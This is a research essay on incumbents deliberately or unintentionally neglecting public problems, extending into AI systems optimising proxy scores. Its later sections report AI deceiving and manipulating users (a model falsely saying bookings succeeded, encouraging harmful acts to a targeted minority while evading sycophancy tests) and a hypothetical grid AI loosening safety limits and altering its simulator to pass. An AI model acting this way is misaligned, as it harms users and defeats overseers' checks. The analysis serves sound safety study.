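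In the model, everyone wants peace, including the politicians, but one politician is more likely to achieve it. That politician also enjoys being in office, so has to weigh the benefit of peace against the loss of an electoral advantage. When the guerrillas are strong, an attack probably won't finish them, so the politician can fight with little electoral risk. When they are weak, an attack might defeat them and remove that advantage. Military success can therefore lead to less fighting, particularly where voters respond most to policy.

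Fergusson and colleagues tested this in Colombia. Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002 by promising to crush the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army that had killed his father. Between March and July 2008, Colombian forces killed the FARC's spokesman, news broke that its founder had died, and soldiers rescued its best-known hostage, Ingrid Betancourt. The researchers compared government military activity in 917 municipalities in the year before and the year after these major setbacks. They assumed that Uribe thought he had the most votes at stake in the 95 municipalities where he had already held televised public meetings.

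The army became less active everywhere, but the drop was largest in those 95 municipalities, from an average of 0.0042 operations a day to 0.0015. Elsewhere, the average fell from 0.0019 to 0.0007. The same test showed no such difference for the previous year.

But operations fell by about 65% in both groups. The 95 municipalities lost more operations because they had more to begin with. Fergusson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that their result holds when they replace each figure x with log(1 + x), a common way of comparing proportional changes in data with many zeros. For daily figures this small, however, log(1 + x) is almost identical to x, so the check does little to test whether the proportional falls differed.

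Other numbers in the study fit the theory better. Guerrilla attacks fell by only 40% in the 95 municipalities, so the army cut its activity by more than the threat declined. But the government might have thought the war was nearly won and moved its troops for ordinary military reasons. The study is the closest thing to a direct test of deliberate neglect, but it doesn't establish the government's motive.

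It also concerns a different use of neglect from the minister's. Uribe gained when voters thought about the guerrillas, so his blame for them would be a negative number in the two-problem model. The minister merely prefers voters to think about the queues rather than the form.

Fergusson and colleagues mention similar accounts of land reform. Bardhan and Mookherjee found that left-wing politicians in West Bengal held back on reforms they favoured, because voters who still wanted land had a reason to re-elect them. Historians of Zimbabwe have suggested that Robert Mugabe delayed land reform for two decades so that he could use it in a political emergency. That emergency came in 2000, when Mugabe lost a referendum and groups with official backing began seizing white-owned farms.

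### Problems that fall on other people

An incumbent can also gain from a problem that drives opponents away. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) named this strategy after James Michael Curley, who first became mayor of Boston in 1914 and served four terms. Curley's supporters were mostly poor and Irish, and the city's richer Protestants of English descent voted against him. He built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish neighbourhoods while the docks rotted and the cobblestones on wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart. He also constantly insulted the Protestants, and many of them moved to the suburbs.

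Suppose a city has 50 people who belong to the mayor's group and 50 who don't. The mayor gets 80% of the first group's votes and 20% of the second's, or 50% overall. If bad services drive out 20 people from the second group, the mayor's share rises to 57.5%. Even if the city's decline reduces support in the mayor's own group to 75%, the mayor still gets 54%. Glaeser and Shleifer show that the strategy works when people vote strongly along group lines, when opponents can easily leave, and when the policies don't waste too much money.

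A leader with a long career ahead has more to gain from pushing people out, because people take years to move away. This reverses the familiar argument that a leader who expects to stay for a long time will look after the place. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, while the US population grew by 63.9%.

The evidence is less convincing in Glaeser and Shleifer's other American case. Coleman Young became Detroit's first Black mayor after narrowly winning the 1973 election, in which voters divided along racial lines. Young cut the police force by 20% in 1976, and rubbish collection fell by half in his early years in office. White residents left in large numbers, and Young never faced such a close election again. But Glaeser and Shleifer admit they can't be sure Young meant to drive anyone out. Americans were moving to suburbs anyway, some white residents were hostile to a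 Black mayor, and the car industry was in decline. Detroit may have cut its police force simply because that decline left it with less money.

*Engineering Crises* (Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2017) explains why a group might vote for policies that it knows could cause a financial crisis. In the paper's model, citizens first vote on how much of a public service everyone should get, and then on whether to pay for it with taxes or debt. If the economy later does badly, the government can't afford to provide the service to everyone, and people with good connections to the state are less likely to go without it.

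Imagine that borrowing saves everyone £100 in tax but leads to a crisis in which many people lose a service worth £180. Someone with connections has a 10% chance of losing it, so expects to lose £18 and comes out £82 ahead. Someone without connections has a 90% chance, so expects to lose £162 and ends up £62 worse off. The connected group will therefore favour borrowing. Saint-Paul and colleagues show that it may even favour a state that is worse at collecting taxes, because crises then happen more often. They don't test this theory on data.

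Neither the Boston model nor the debt model involves distraction. Curley's opponents could see that their streets were falling apart. But both models suggest that an incumbent might tolerate a growing problem for years because other people suffer most of the damage. The minister's case is similar, since the hour-long waits on the benefits line mostly affect other people.

### Foreign conflicts and busy news days

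Political scientists have studied distraction most in connection with war. According to the diversionary theory of war, leaders start or escalate conflicts abroad to draw attention away from trouble at home. The evidence for this is mixed, as Liporace notes in a paper on such conflicts. Wars are rare, and a leader who faces protests at home may also face real threats from abroad.

Because there are few wars to study, *Diversionary Escalation* (Ayers, Blair and colleagues, 2026) examines how violence rose and fell within one. It uses 1.8 million incidents that international monitors recorded in eastern Ukraine between 2015 and early 2022, when Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. After opposition protests in Russia, separatist violence increased and Russian television, radio and newspapers became more hostile towards Ukraine. In a summary of the research, the Harris School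 of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, argues that a conflict fought through others is well suited to diverting attention because it is cheap and the government can deny involvement.

This is closer to the minister's plan than a new war would be, because the conflict already existed and the Russian government could let it get worse. But if Russia ordered the attacks, it did more than neglect a ceasefire. The data cover violence, protests and news coverage, so the motive has to be inferred from how they moved together. The inference is fairly good, since the news coverage is hard to explain as a side effect of the fighting.

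The public may not respond as the theory requires. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, surveyed people in China using multimedia material about either the coronavirus or an economic slowdown, both possible sources of discontent. Across hundreds of versions of the analysis, they found no sign that conditions at home changed the foreign policy people wanted. This is evidence against the idea that unhappy citizens demand aggression, but weaker evidence against distraction, which only requires people to look at something else. Leaders may also try distraction even if it doesn't work.

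Evidence on the timing of unpopular decisions is stronger. Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, found that over four decades US presidents were more likely to sign executive orders just before days when other stories dominated the news. This happened only under divided government, when Congress was more likely to object, and only with predictable news, as one would expect if the presidents' staff were planning ahead. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018) found that Israeli attacks on Palestinians were also more likely just before days when predictable events filled the American news. The pattern held for attacks that risked civilian casualties and could easily wait.

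The electoral calendar may also affect leaders' foreign policy. *The Consequences of Electoral Uncertainty in Foreign Policy-Making* (2024) links opinion polls to threats, sanctions and uses of force, and concludes that domestic elections significantly influence these decisions.

Politicians also change the subject directly. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020) examined Donald Trump's first two years as president. When the New York Times and ABC News increased their coverage of the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, Trump tweeted more about China, jobs and immigration. The two outlets covered the investigation less the next day. This is a correlation, but it is the pattern we would expect if the tweets were a successful distraction.

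All this makes it believable that incumbents manage attention on purpose. But they have less reason to let a real problem grow when easier methods are available. A tweet takes little effort, and a president who waits for a busy news day harms nobody by waiting. Neglect is slower and riskier, so the minister would probably consider it only if the story about the form looked likely to run for months.

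### What AI could add

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) comes close to this idea. It discusses developments that would not destroy humanity themselves but could make a catastrophe more likely or weaken the response to one. One example is an AI arms race between states, which would leave governments with less attention and money for other dangers. The paper compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when some writers warned that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation.

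This claim is weaker than one of deliberate neglect, because the governments in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account don't want the other dangers to grow and would presumably deal with them if they had time. The argument that AI could make deliberate neglect easier is a reconstruction that combines Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's point about limited attention with the research on Colombia, Boston and Ukraine. None of those works makes this argument.

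AI might help the minister predict blame. Suppose the minister thinks c is equally likely to be 0.125 or 0.5. Letting the queues grow would reduce the loss by 1 in the first case and increase it by 2 in the second. Because that would raise the loss on average, a cautious minister would hire the operators or at least leave things alone. A model trained on polls, complaints and news coverage might show which value was right, and the minister could then let the queues grow only when that would reduce the loss. Better forecasts wouldn't always lead to more neglect, because they would also restrain a reckless minister who had underestimated the public's anger.

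Such forecasts might not be very accurate. An opposition party can change whom people blame with one effective speech, and a government that punishes critics will have poor data on what its citizens think. Polling firms and political consultants already sell this kind of advice, so the main difference with AI may be that a junior minister could afford a separate forecast for every item in the backlog.

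AI could also give an incumbent more precise control over which problems to neglect. Curley had to neglect whole districts, but software that assigns repair crews or call-centre staff could neglect particular streets or types of caller, and add staff when queues grew longer than was useful to the incumbent. In the model, this would stop the severity from drifting past 12 towards 28. This works for phone queues because adding staff shortens them quickly. It would be much less useful for an epidemic or an insurgency, which may not shrink when the incumbent tries to reduce it after letting it grow.

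The largest change might be that nobody has to order the neglect. Today, a minister who wants longer queues must tell a manager not to hire, and the manager might resign or call a newspaper. Moore's email reached the press within weeks. With AI, the minister could ask for a staffing plan that keeps "reputational risk" low, and the software might leave the vacancies open because its forecasts link shorter queues to more stories about the form. A minister who understood this and approved the plan would be neglecting the queues deliberately, even though the request looked harmless. If nobody noticed the plan's effect, the neglect would be unintended and would need a different remedy.

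In the model, whether the incumbent gains by letting the queues grow depends on the chance of exposure. The expected loss is 7.8 if that chance is 30% and 6.6 if it is 10%, compared with 7 for doing nothing. AI may not reduce the chance of exposure, because software can store every request, forecast and draft, whereas two people talking in a corridor leave no record. An incumbent would have to prevent this storage or keep outsiders from reading the records.

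### Whether anyone can study inaction

A theory of deliberate neglect can easily become impossible to disprove. Every unsolved problem benefits somebody, if only the people who would have had to pay for the solution, so a suspicious observer could conclude that any problem was neglected on purpose.

Political scientists had this argument about disputes that never reach a decision, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecisions. Nelson Polsby objected in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) that an infinite number of things fail to happen, and that researchers need some way to choose the ones that matter. In the 1980 edition he added that any state of affairs benefits some people more than others, but that benefiting from it doesn't show that they created it or could keep it in place.

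In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) argued that the idea of nondecisions relied on unrealistic assumptions about politics and required data that researchers often couldn't get. Even the data they could get wouldn't show who held power. Wolfinger also complained that Bachrach and Baratz had stretched the term to cover almost anything. In their study of Baltimore, they counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision because it helped keep moderate and militant Black residents apart. If supporting integration and refusing to support it both count as suppression, no evidence could show that the association wasn't engaged in suppression.

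Wolfinger gives another good reason for caution, which is that people with a reputation for power don't necessarily have it. A researcher in Seattle identified a group of businessmen whom others regarded as the city's most influential people. Most of them favoured a proposed law to weaken trade unions, but they were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed.

Crenson in effect replied by comparing cities. East Chicago regulated its air long before Gary did. Its population was similar, but it had several steel companies instead of one and no strong party organisation. Crenson also found, from the interviews in 51 cities, that air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where people thought industry was powerful. An activist in Gary gave Crenson some idea of how this worked, recalling that US Steel's executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing.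 The activist said: "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!"

Anyone who says that inaction was an exercise of power must show what would otherwise have happened and how the inaction prevented it. This is the main difficulty, and Lukes thinks the case meets it. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done, and the activist's story suggests how US Steel's silence stopped it. Lukes also sees that the case has limits. It is easy to assume that people would rather not breathe poison if they can have clean air without losing their jobs, but on most political questions it is much harder to know what people would want.

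Crenson's comparison is convincing as a study of influence, but it doesn't establish intent. Lukes doesn't think power requires intent, since a company can keep an issue quiet without being aware of it. Deliberate neglect does require intent, so Crenson's method can provide only part of the evidence for it. The study of executive orders comes closer to testing intent because it compares situations in which a president had more or less to gain from a distracted public. A similar test for the ministry would compare regional offices with equally long queues and equal budgets. If queues lasted longer only in regions where the newspapers were writing about the form, honest priorities would not explain the difference well.

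An AI system could make such tests easier if somebody keeps the right records. These would include the goal officials set for the system, every change to that goal, the options the system produced, its forecasts of cost and blame, and a log of who read them. Auditors would also need to see the ministry's budget to check whether it could have afforded more operators.

| Explanation for the long queues | What the records would show |
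|---|---|
| Incompetence | The forecasts missed the queues, or officials approved a remedy that failed |
| Honest priorities | Officials knew about the queues but spent the money on something more urgent, and the ranking stays the same without the blame forecasts |
| Deliberate neglect | Officials saw an affordable remedy and a forecast that longer queues would help them, then chose to wait |
| Creating a crisis | An instruction or a change to the system made the queues longer |
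| Exploiting a crisis | The queues had a cause outside the ministry's control, and officials moved bad news to coincide with them |
| Neglect that nobody intended | The system favoured longer queues, but no official asked for this or saw the forecasts |

If the ministry had saved the software and its inputs, auditors could also run the staffing plan again without the forecasts of blame, a test that was impossible in Gary. If the original plan left 40 vacancies open and the new one filled them all, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts had kept the queues long. To show that the minister had wanted this, the auditors would still need to know whether the minister had read the forecasts, and a careful minister might have asked to see only the final plan.

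## Problems that worsen because an AI system is rewarded for the wrong thing

The phone queues in the invented ministry could also grow without anyone wanting them to or seeing a forecast of blame. If the staffing software is scored only on letters answered, it will move staff from the phones to the mail, and the minister may sincerely believe that the department is improving. This is unordered neglect, in which a problem worsens because a system's objective omits it or rewards its persistence, though nobody chose that result. It can protect an incumbent as well as deliberate neglect can, and auditors won't find a minister who ordered it.

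### Racketeering without a racketeer

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by asking who is accountable and what they expected.

| Type of risk | Who created the technology, and what they expected |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of them mainly accountable |
| Bigger than expected | One group, which expected no major effect on society |
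| Worse than expected | One group, which expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | One group, which foresaw harm but didn't aim at it |
| Criminal weaponisation | A group outside government that intended harm |
| State weaponisation | A government body that intended harm |

Unordered neglect belongs mostly under "worse than expected", though it can also arise where nobody is mainly accountable. One of its causes is what Critch and Russell call racketeering. A gang that breaks shop windows and then sells protection is running a racket. An AI system whose score rises when people use it more may similarly learn, without any deliberate plan, to create or prolong users' problems because those problems make users rely on it.

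In Critch and Russell's fictional story "The Corrupt Mediator", a company's software helps neighbouring governments negotiate laws and treaties. The company treats engagement as a proxy for good performance. The software learns to settle small disputes, which pleases the officials involved, while the agreements between their governments grow more and more complicated. Eventually the governments depend on the software to handle foreign affairs. Trade declines and wars become more frequent, although the company wanted neither.

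In the story, the software can make governments dependent on it without planning to. Suppose it can settle a fishing dispute with either a permanent quota or one that both sides must renegotiate every year. Officials are equally pleased with either at first, but the annual quota brings them back to the software, so training favours it. After a few thousand such choices, no government could easily switch to another supplier.

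In "Harmful A/B Testing", a firm called X-corp automatically tries different settings on its users and keeps whichever attract more people. The system finds that user numbers rise when users cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees ask for better checks, but the firm keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside organisation to investigate, but the testing system is too opaque for the auditors to prove anything, and X-corp carries on.

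X-corp's conduct is close to deliberate neglect, because its managers had a warning and a good financial reason not to follow it up, whereas the makers of the mediation software were unaware of any problem. Both stories show how racketeering could arise by accident, but they are invented and so are not evidence that it has.

### Why goals outside the score suffer

A system can also neglect a problem simply because its score leaves that problem out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which this happens. In its model, people value L attributes, such as clean streets and sound water pipes, and always prefer more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so once these are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's score rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest, and the AI raises the score as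 high as it can.

This process can settle only when every ignored attribute has reached its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the AI could raise the score by giving up a little of that attribute to gain more of one that counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a social media feed. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and effect on the community, and its total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (these values are invented), for a total of 16. An AI that maximises only revenue and engagement quality may improve the feed at first, since the total is 20 when all four are at 5, and a company that checked at that point would see an improvement. But the AI will continue until revenue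 and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.

The total eventually falls below any given level if, in addition, gains in some attributes cannot indefinitely make up for losses in others and at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

The assumptions are strong, because real systems often stop well short of the highest possible score, and goals sometimes support each other instead of competing. A bakery manager whose bonus depends only on sales still has to keep the bread edible, or customers will stop buying it. A goal that the score leaves out is therefore in most danger when neglecting it takes a long time to lower the score.

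### Closing complaints while the pipes decay

Water pipes are a good example, because they decay slowly and out of sight. Suppose a city has ten repair crews. In a year, one crew can either close 500 complaints about potholes and streetlights or replace 2 km of worn-out pipe. Since 8 km of pipe wears out each year, the city has always kept four crews on pipes. Now the city lets an AI system assign the crews, and it scores the system by how many complaints are closed.

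Replacing a pipe closes no complaints, so the system moves all ten crews to potholes and streetlights. Worn-out pipe starts to burst the following year, at a rate of about five bursts per kilometre a year. A crew can repair 100 bursts a year, and 20 households complain about each burst.

| | Old plan | AI plan, first year | AI plan, sixth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews replacing pipes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
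| Crews repairing bursts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crews on potholes and streetlights | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Worn-out pipe at start of year | 0 km | 0 km | 40 km |
| Bursts | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Complaints closed | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

The numbers are invented and assume that there are always enough pothole complaints to keep a crew busy. At first the system neglects the pipes only because maintaining them doesn't raise its score. By the sixth year, a crew can close 2,000 complaints a year by repairing burst pipes but only 500 by filling potholes, so the system scores higher because of the decay it allowed.

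The mayor can truthfully tell voters that the city closes more than twice as many complaints as before. A challenger who wants to dispute that record needs a survey of the pipes, but the city has stopped sending crews to inspect them. The AI has made the mayor harder to vote out, even though the mayor has said nothing dishonest. The neglect becomes deliberate if an engineer explains what is happening and the mayor waits until after the election to change how the AI is scored.

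Real systems usually pick up some of what their designers want beyond the score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the score drives the system's behaviour. The paper adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. In the AI version, any goal that nobody evaluates keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose four crews on pipes is the right number, the value of each kind of work rises with the square root of the crews assigned to it, and the score gives complaints their proper weight. With λ at 0.5, the system would leave about 1.4 crews on pipes, which is better than none but too few to stop the pipes from decaying.

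Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools, because any two tools can go wrong together. If every tool and every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has 55 things to get right and an agent with 100 tools has 5,050. Evaluators who check five things per tool would cover about 91% of these for the first agent and 10% for the second. This may overstate the problem, because one check of a final result can cover many combinations at once, as when a pressure test on a street's water supply finds a leak whichever two tools caused it.

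### What a system would learn from voters

Votes have long been a proxy for how well elected officials govern. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American data on disasters, government spending and elections. They estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, yet they found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

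Suppose a state governor has $10 million to spend and an AI adviser trained to increase the governor's approval. Spending the money on flood defences would prevent about $150 million of damage. But in the adviser's training data, approval rises after governments send relief and doesn't move when they build defences, so it recommends saving the money for relief. Unless voters also blame the governor for the next flood, sending relief could then make the governor more popular, so the adviser's objective rewards a flood that neither the governor nor the programmers wanted.

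Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys of Americans, large majorities wanted more spending on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it more than for relief. Survey answers don't always match votes, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

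Both findings could be right. An AI adviser that learned from election results would favour relief, while one that learned from surveys describing both options would favour prevention, even though the voters were the same people. The adviser that learned from elections would also repeat the legislators' mistake with much more data behind it, when telling voters about the flood defences might be the cheaper remedy.

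### Systems that change their users

An AI system can also raise its score by changing the people whose behaviour determines it. The early evidence comes from simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a small news recommender that showed each simulated user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earned a reward for every click. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, as some research on social media suggests. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. No user's chance of clicking a post could rise above 75%.

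The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the other side, although few users clicked them, before switching to the user's own side. This could earn more clicks overall because seeing opposing posts made users more likely to click on posts from their own side. To illustrate with invented numbers, 30 left-wing posts would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If showing eight right-wing posts first raised the chance of a click on each left-wing post to 75%, the total would be about 17. The recommender used this tactic on every user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified. They built this effect into the model, so the experiment shows that software can find and exploit it by itself, but not that it exists in real feeds.

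Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained actual language models, though still on simulated users. They rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, for answers that the simulated users liked. The model learned to tell users that a failed ticket booking had succeeded, and to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they asked for encouragement.

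In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed no difference from the original model. Some safeguards also backfired. When another AI system removed harmful conversations from the training data, a travel-booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

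That last result is the study's most relevant one for an incumbent. A benefits chatbot rewarded for satisfied callers might learn to talk claimants out of appealing, which would make the faulty form look like less of a problem. But the simulated users were language models told what to like, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting. They think it is plausible for small minorities of users, and the 2% experiment relies only on that.

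### What happened with real users

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users had gone well, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

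*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-controlled test at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to different versions of the chatbot. Giving predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 increased the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%.

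Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, with a small drop in helpfulness at the lower weight and a larger one at the higher weight. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often use a heart to say goodbye. The measure went wrong with real users, but in a fairly harmless way. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was worse off, and neither this experiment nor OpenAI's account shows a system creating problems so that users would depend on it.

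Research from 2026 makes the link between human approval and flattery look weaker than it once did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It proves that this training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are over-represented among those that earn high rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three large collections of human judgements for this pattern. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the preference was often strongest where the user was right.

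The averages combine some very different results. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. So what a model learns depends on whose approval its developers collect and how they ask for it.

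Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that models became more sycophantic when they had information about the user. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile just before a question increased unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, so the study tested existing models but did not measure live conversations. Developers can also cause sycophancy by training models to be pleasant. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by about 8 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when users stated their own beliefs. A ministry that asks for a warm chatbot with a long memory may therefore get one that agrees too readily, even if it never trains the chatbot on callers' ratings.

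### Whether better scores are enough

The obvious response is to measure something better. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people enjoy today and regret next month. It would help less with racketeering if the company judged satisfaction by whether people kept coming back, because the governments in "The Corrupt Mediator" would count as satisfied for decades. A company needs some measure of benefit that is separate from use, even if it only asks people regularly how their dealings with each other are going.

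The city could score its system on how few complaints it receives instead of how many it closes. A system that planned several years ahead would then have a reason to replace the pipes, but also a reason to make the complaints form harder to find.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, think this will keep happening with very capable systems. They imagine an AI that manages the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors shut equipment down to protect it, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The utility could forbid both changes once it knew about them, but there are too many other ways to cheat to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, specifying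 a safe fixed objective would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That is much too pessimistic about ordinary learning, though they argue that a limited form of generalisation wouldn't solve the problem. They also prove that limiting how hard a system pursues an imperfect objective can make that objective useful again. For the city, that might mean letting the AI reassign two crews but never all ten.

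Audits can cover what a score leaves out if they measure outcomes. The auditors of X-corp failed because they tried to understand its software. They might have done better by asking users about their problems, since X-corp was already showing different settings to different groups and could have compared their answers. Similarly, the city needs to dig up some pipes every year, and someone other than the mayor should choose where. It can do this without knowing how the AI assigns crews. Wang and Huang suggest estimating which goals a system will neglect before it launches, by comparing each goal's weight in the reward with the weight people give it. This would help with goals that someone has thought to list.

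Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the AI leave unchanged the attributes that the score ignores. Every gain in a well-designed score is then a real gain, but they admit that it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of things. The second is for people to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the AI wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing the score. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. In the model, people also see the whole state of the world whenever they revise the score, but people running a city can't see the state of its buried pipes.

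Some users will leave a system that harms them, which gives companies a reason to fix the harms that people notice. OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering model, partly in response to user feedback. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will also stop trusting the booking assistant. But someone the assistant talked out of travelling may never realise what happened, and racketeering makes leaving harder the longer it goes on. Others can't easily leave, because claimants can't get their disability benefits from another ministry and few people will sell their house over a suspicion about the water main.

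Critch and Russell see some promise in assistance games, in which an AI system aims to serve a person's preferences instead of maximizing a fixed score. The system starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from what the person does. Deceiving the person would make the system's evidence about their preferences less reliable, and creating problems for the person would be a poor way to serve them. Critch and Russell admit that such a system can still malfunction if its designers set up the game wrongly. The simplest form of assistance game also doesn't account for technology that changes people's preferences, as the news recommender did.

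They add that serving one person is much simpler than protecting a society, where the system, its makers, its users and everybody else may have different goals. This is a serious limit for public institutions. An assistant that learned the benefits minister's preferences perfectly would have no reason to flatter the minister or make the minister dependent on it. But it would have little reason to take account of the people waiting on the phone if the minister had never thought about them.

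## How writers on catastrophic risk argue from entrenched power to catastrophe

Long phone queues can make people's lives miserable, but they are nowhere near what AI risk researchers mean by a catastrophe. These researchers often have in mind an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that never ended. Getting from entrenched power to something that bad takes several steps, and the main texts rarely set them out in order. This version is a reconstruction from three of them:

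1. AI becomes able to do most of the work that economic, political and military power depends on.
2. A few people or organisations keep control of the most capable systems.
3. They turn that control into political power.
4. The checks that would normally stop them fail.
5. The outcome is severe for most people.
6. It is very hard to reverse.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability of premise 4 is the chance that the checks fail once a few people already have the AI and the political power. People who disagree only moderately about each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion. If one reader gives every premise a 90% chance, given the ones before it, and another gives each of them 60%, the first should put the conclusion at 0.9^6, or about 53%, and the second at about 5%.

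### Three versions of the argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give the shortest version of this argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sort the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They place concentration of power under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. In their account, a government that fears AI-assisted terrorism might monitor everyone closely and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which then becomes impossible to remove.

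Writers on catastrophic risk support premise 2 by pointing out that few actors own the necessary data centres, computing power and data. For premises 3 and 4, they argue that surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons would let a small group suppress dissent without recruiting millions of willing officials. Companies, which already lobby against rules they dislike, might drown out citizens altogether. For premise 6, they observe that dictatorships have often been vulnerable when the dictator died, whereas AI could provide continuity. They also worry about moral progress, because powerful AI systems trained in the 1960s would have absorbed that decade's prejudices, and many people at the time would have seen no problem.

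Most of these claims get only a few sentences, and the only story in the chapter is about a virus. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to list what could go wrong, and they acknowledge that some of their catastrophes are incompatible with each other. Their example of a government fact-checking AI deserves more attention than they give it. A government could build one that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers about a few sensitive subjects, such as its own human rights abuses. Anyone who tested the AI on ordinary questions would have good reason to trust it.

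Hadshar argues the case in much more detail in a profile for 80,000 Hours, supporting premise 1 with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of automating every human occupation by 2116. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the dates matter less than the 69-year gap between the answers to two questions that sound nearly the same.

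For premise 2, Hadshar argues that the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Fewer people could also control each organisation, because large organisations now have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, and a company staffed by AI would have far fewer people to persuade. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

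Hadshar then describes three ways in which this could become political power. The first is a power grab, such as a coup carried out with military AI. The second is for one company to outgrow the rest of the economy. A company that started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every year, while everyone else's grew by 3% a year, would have 99% after about 14 years. No company earns even 1% today, and Hadshar mentions many complications, but the calculation shows why a lasting monopoly on fast growth would be so dangerous.

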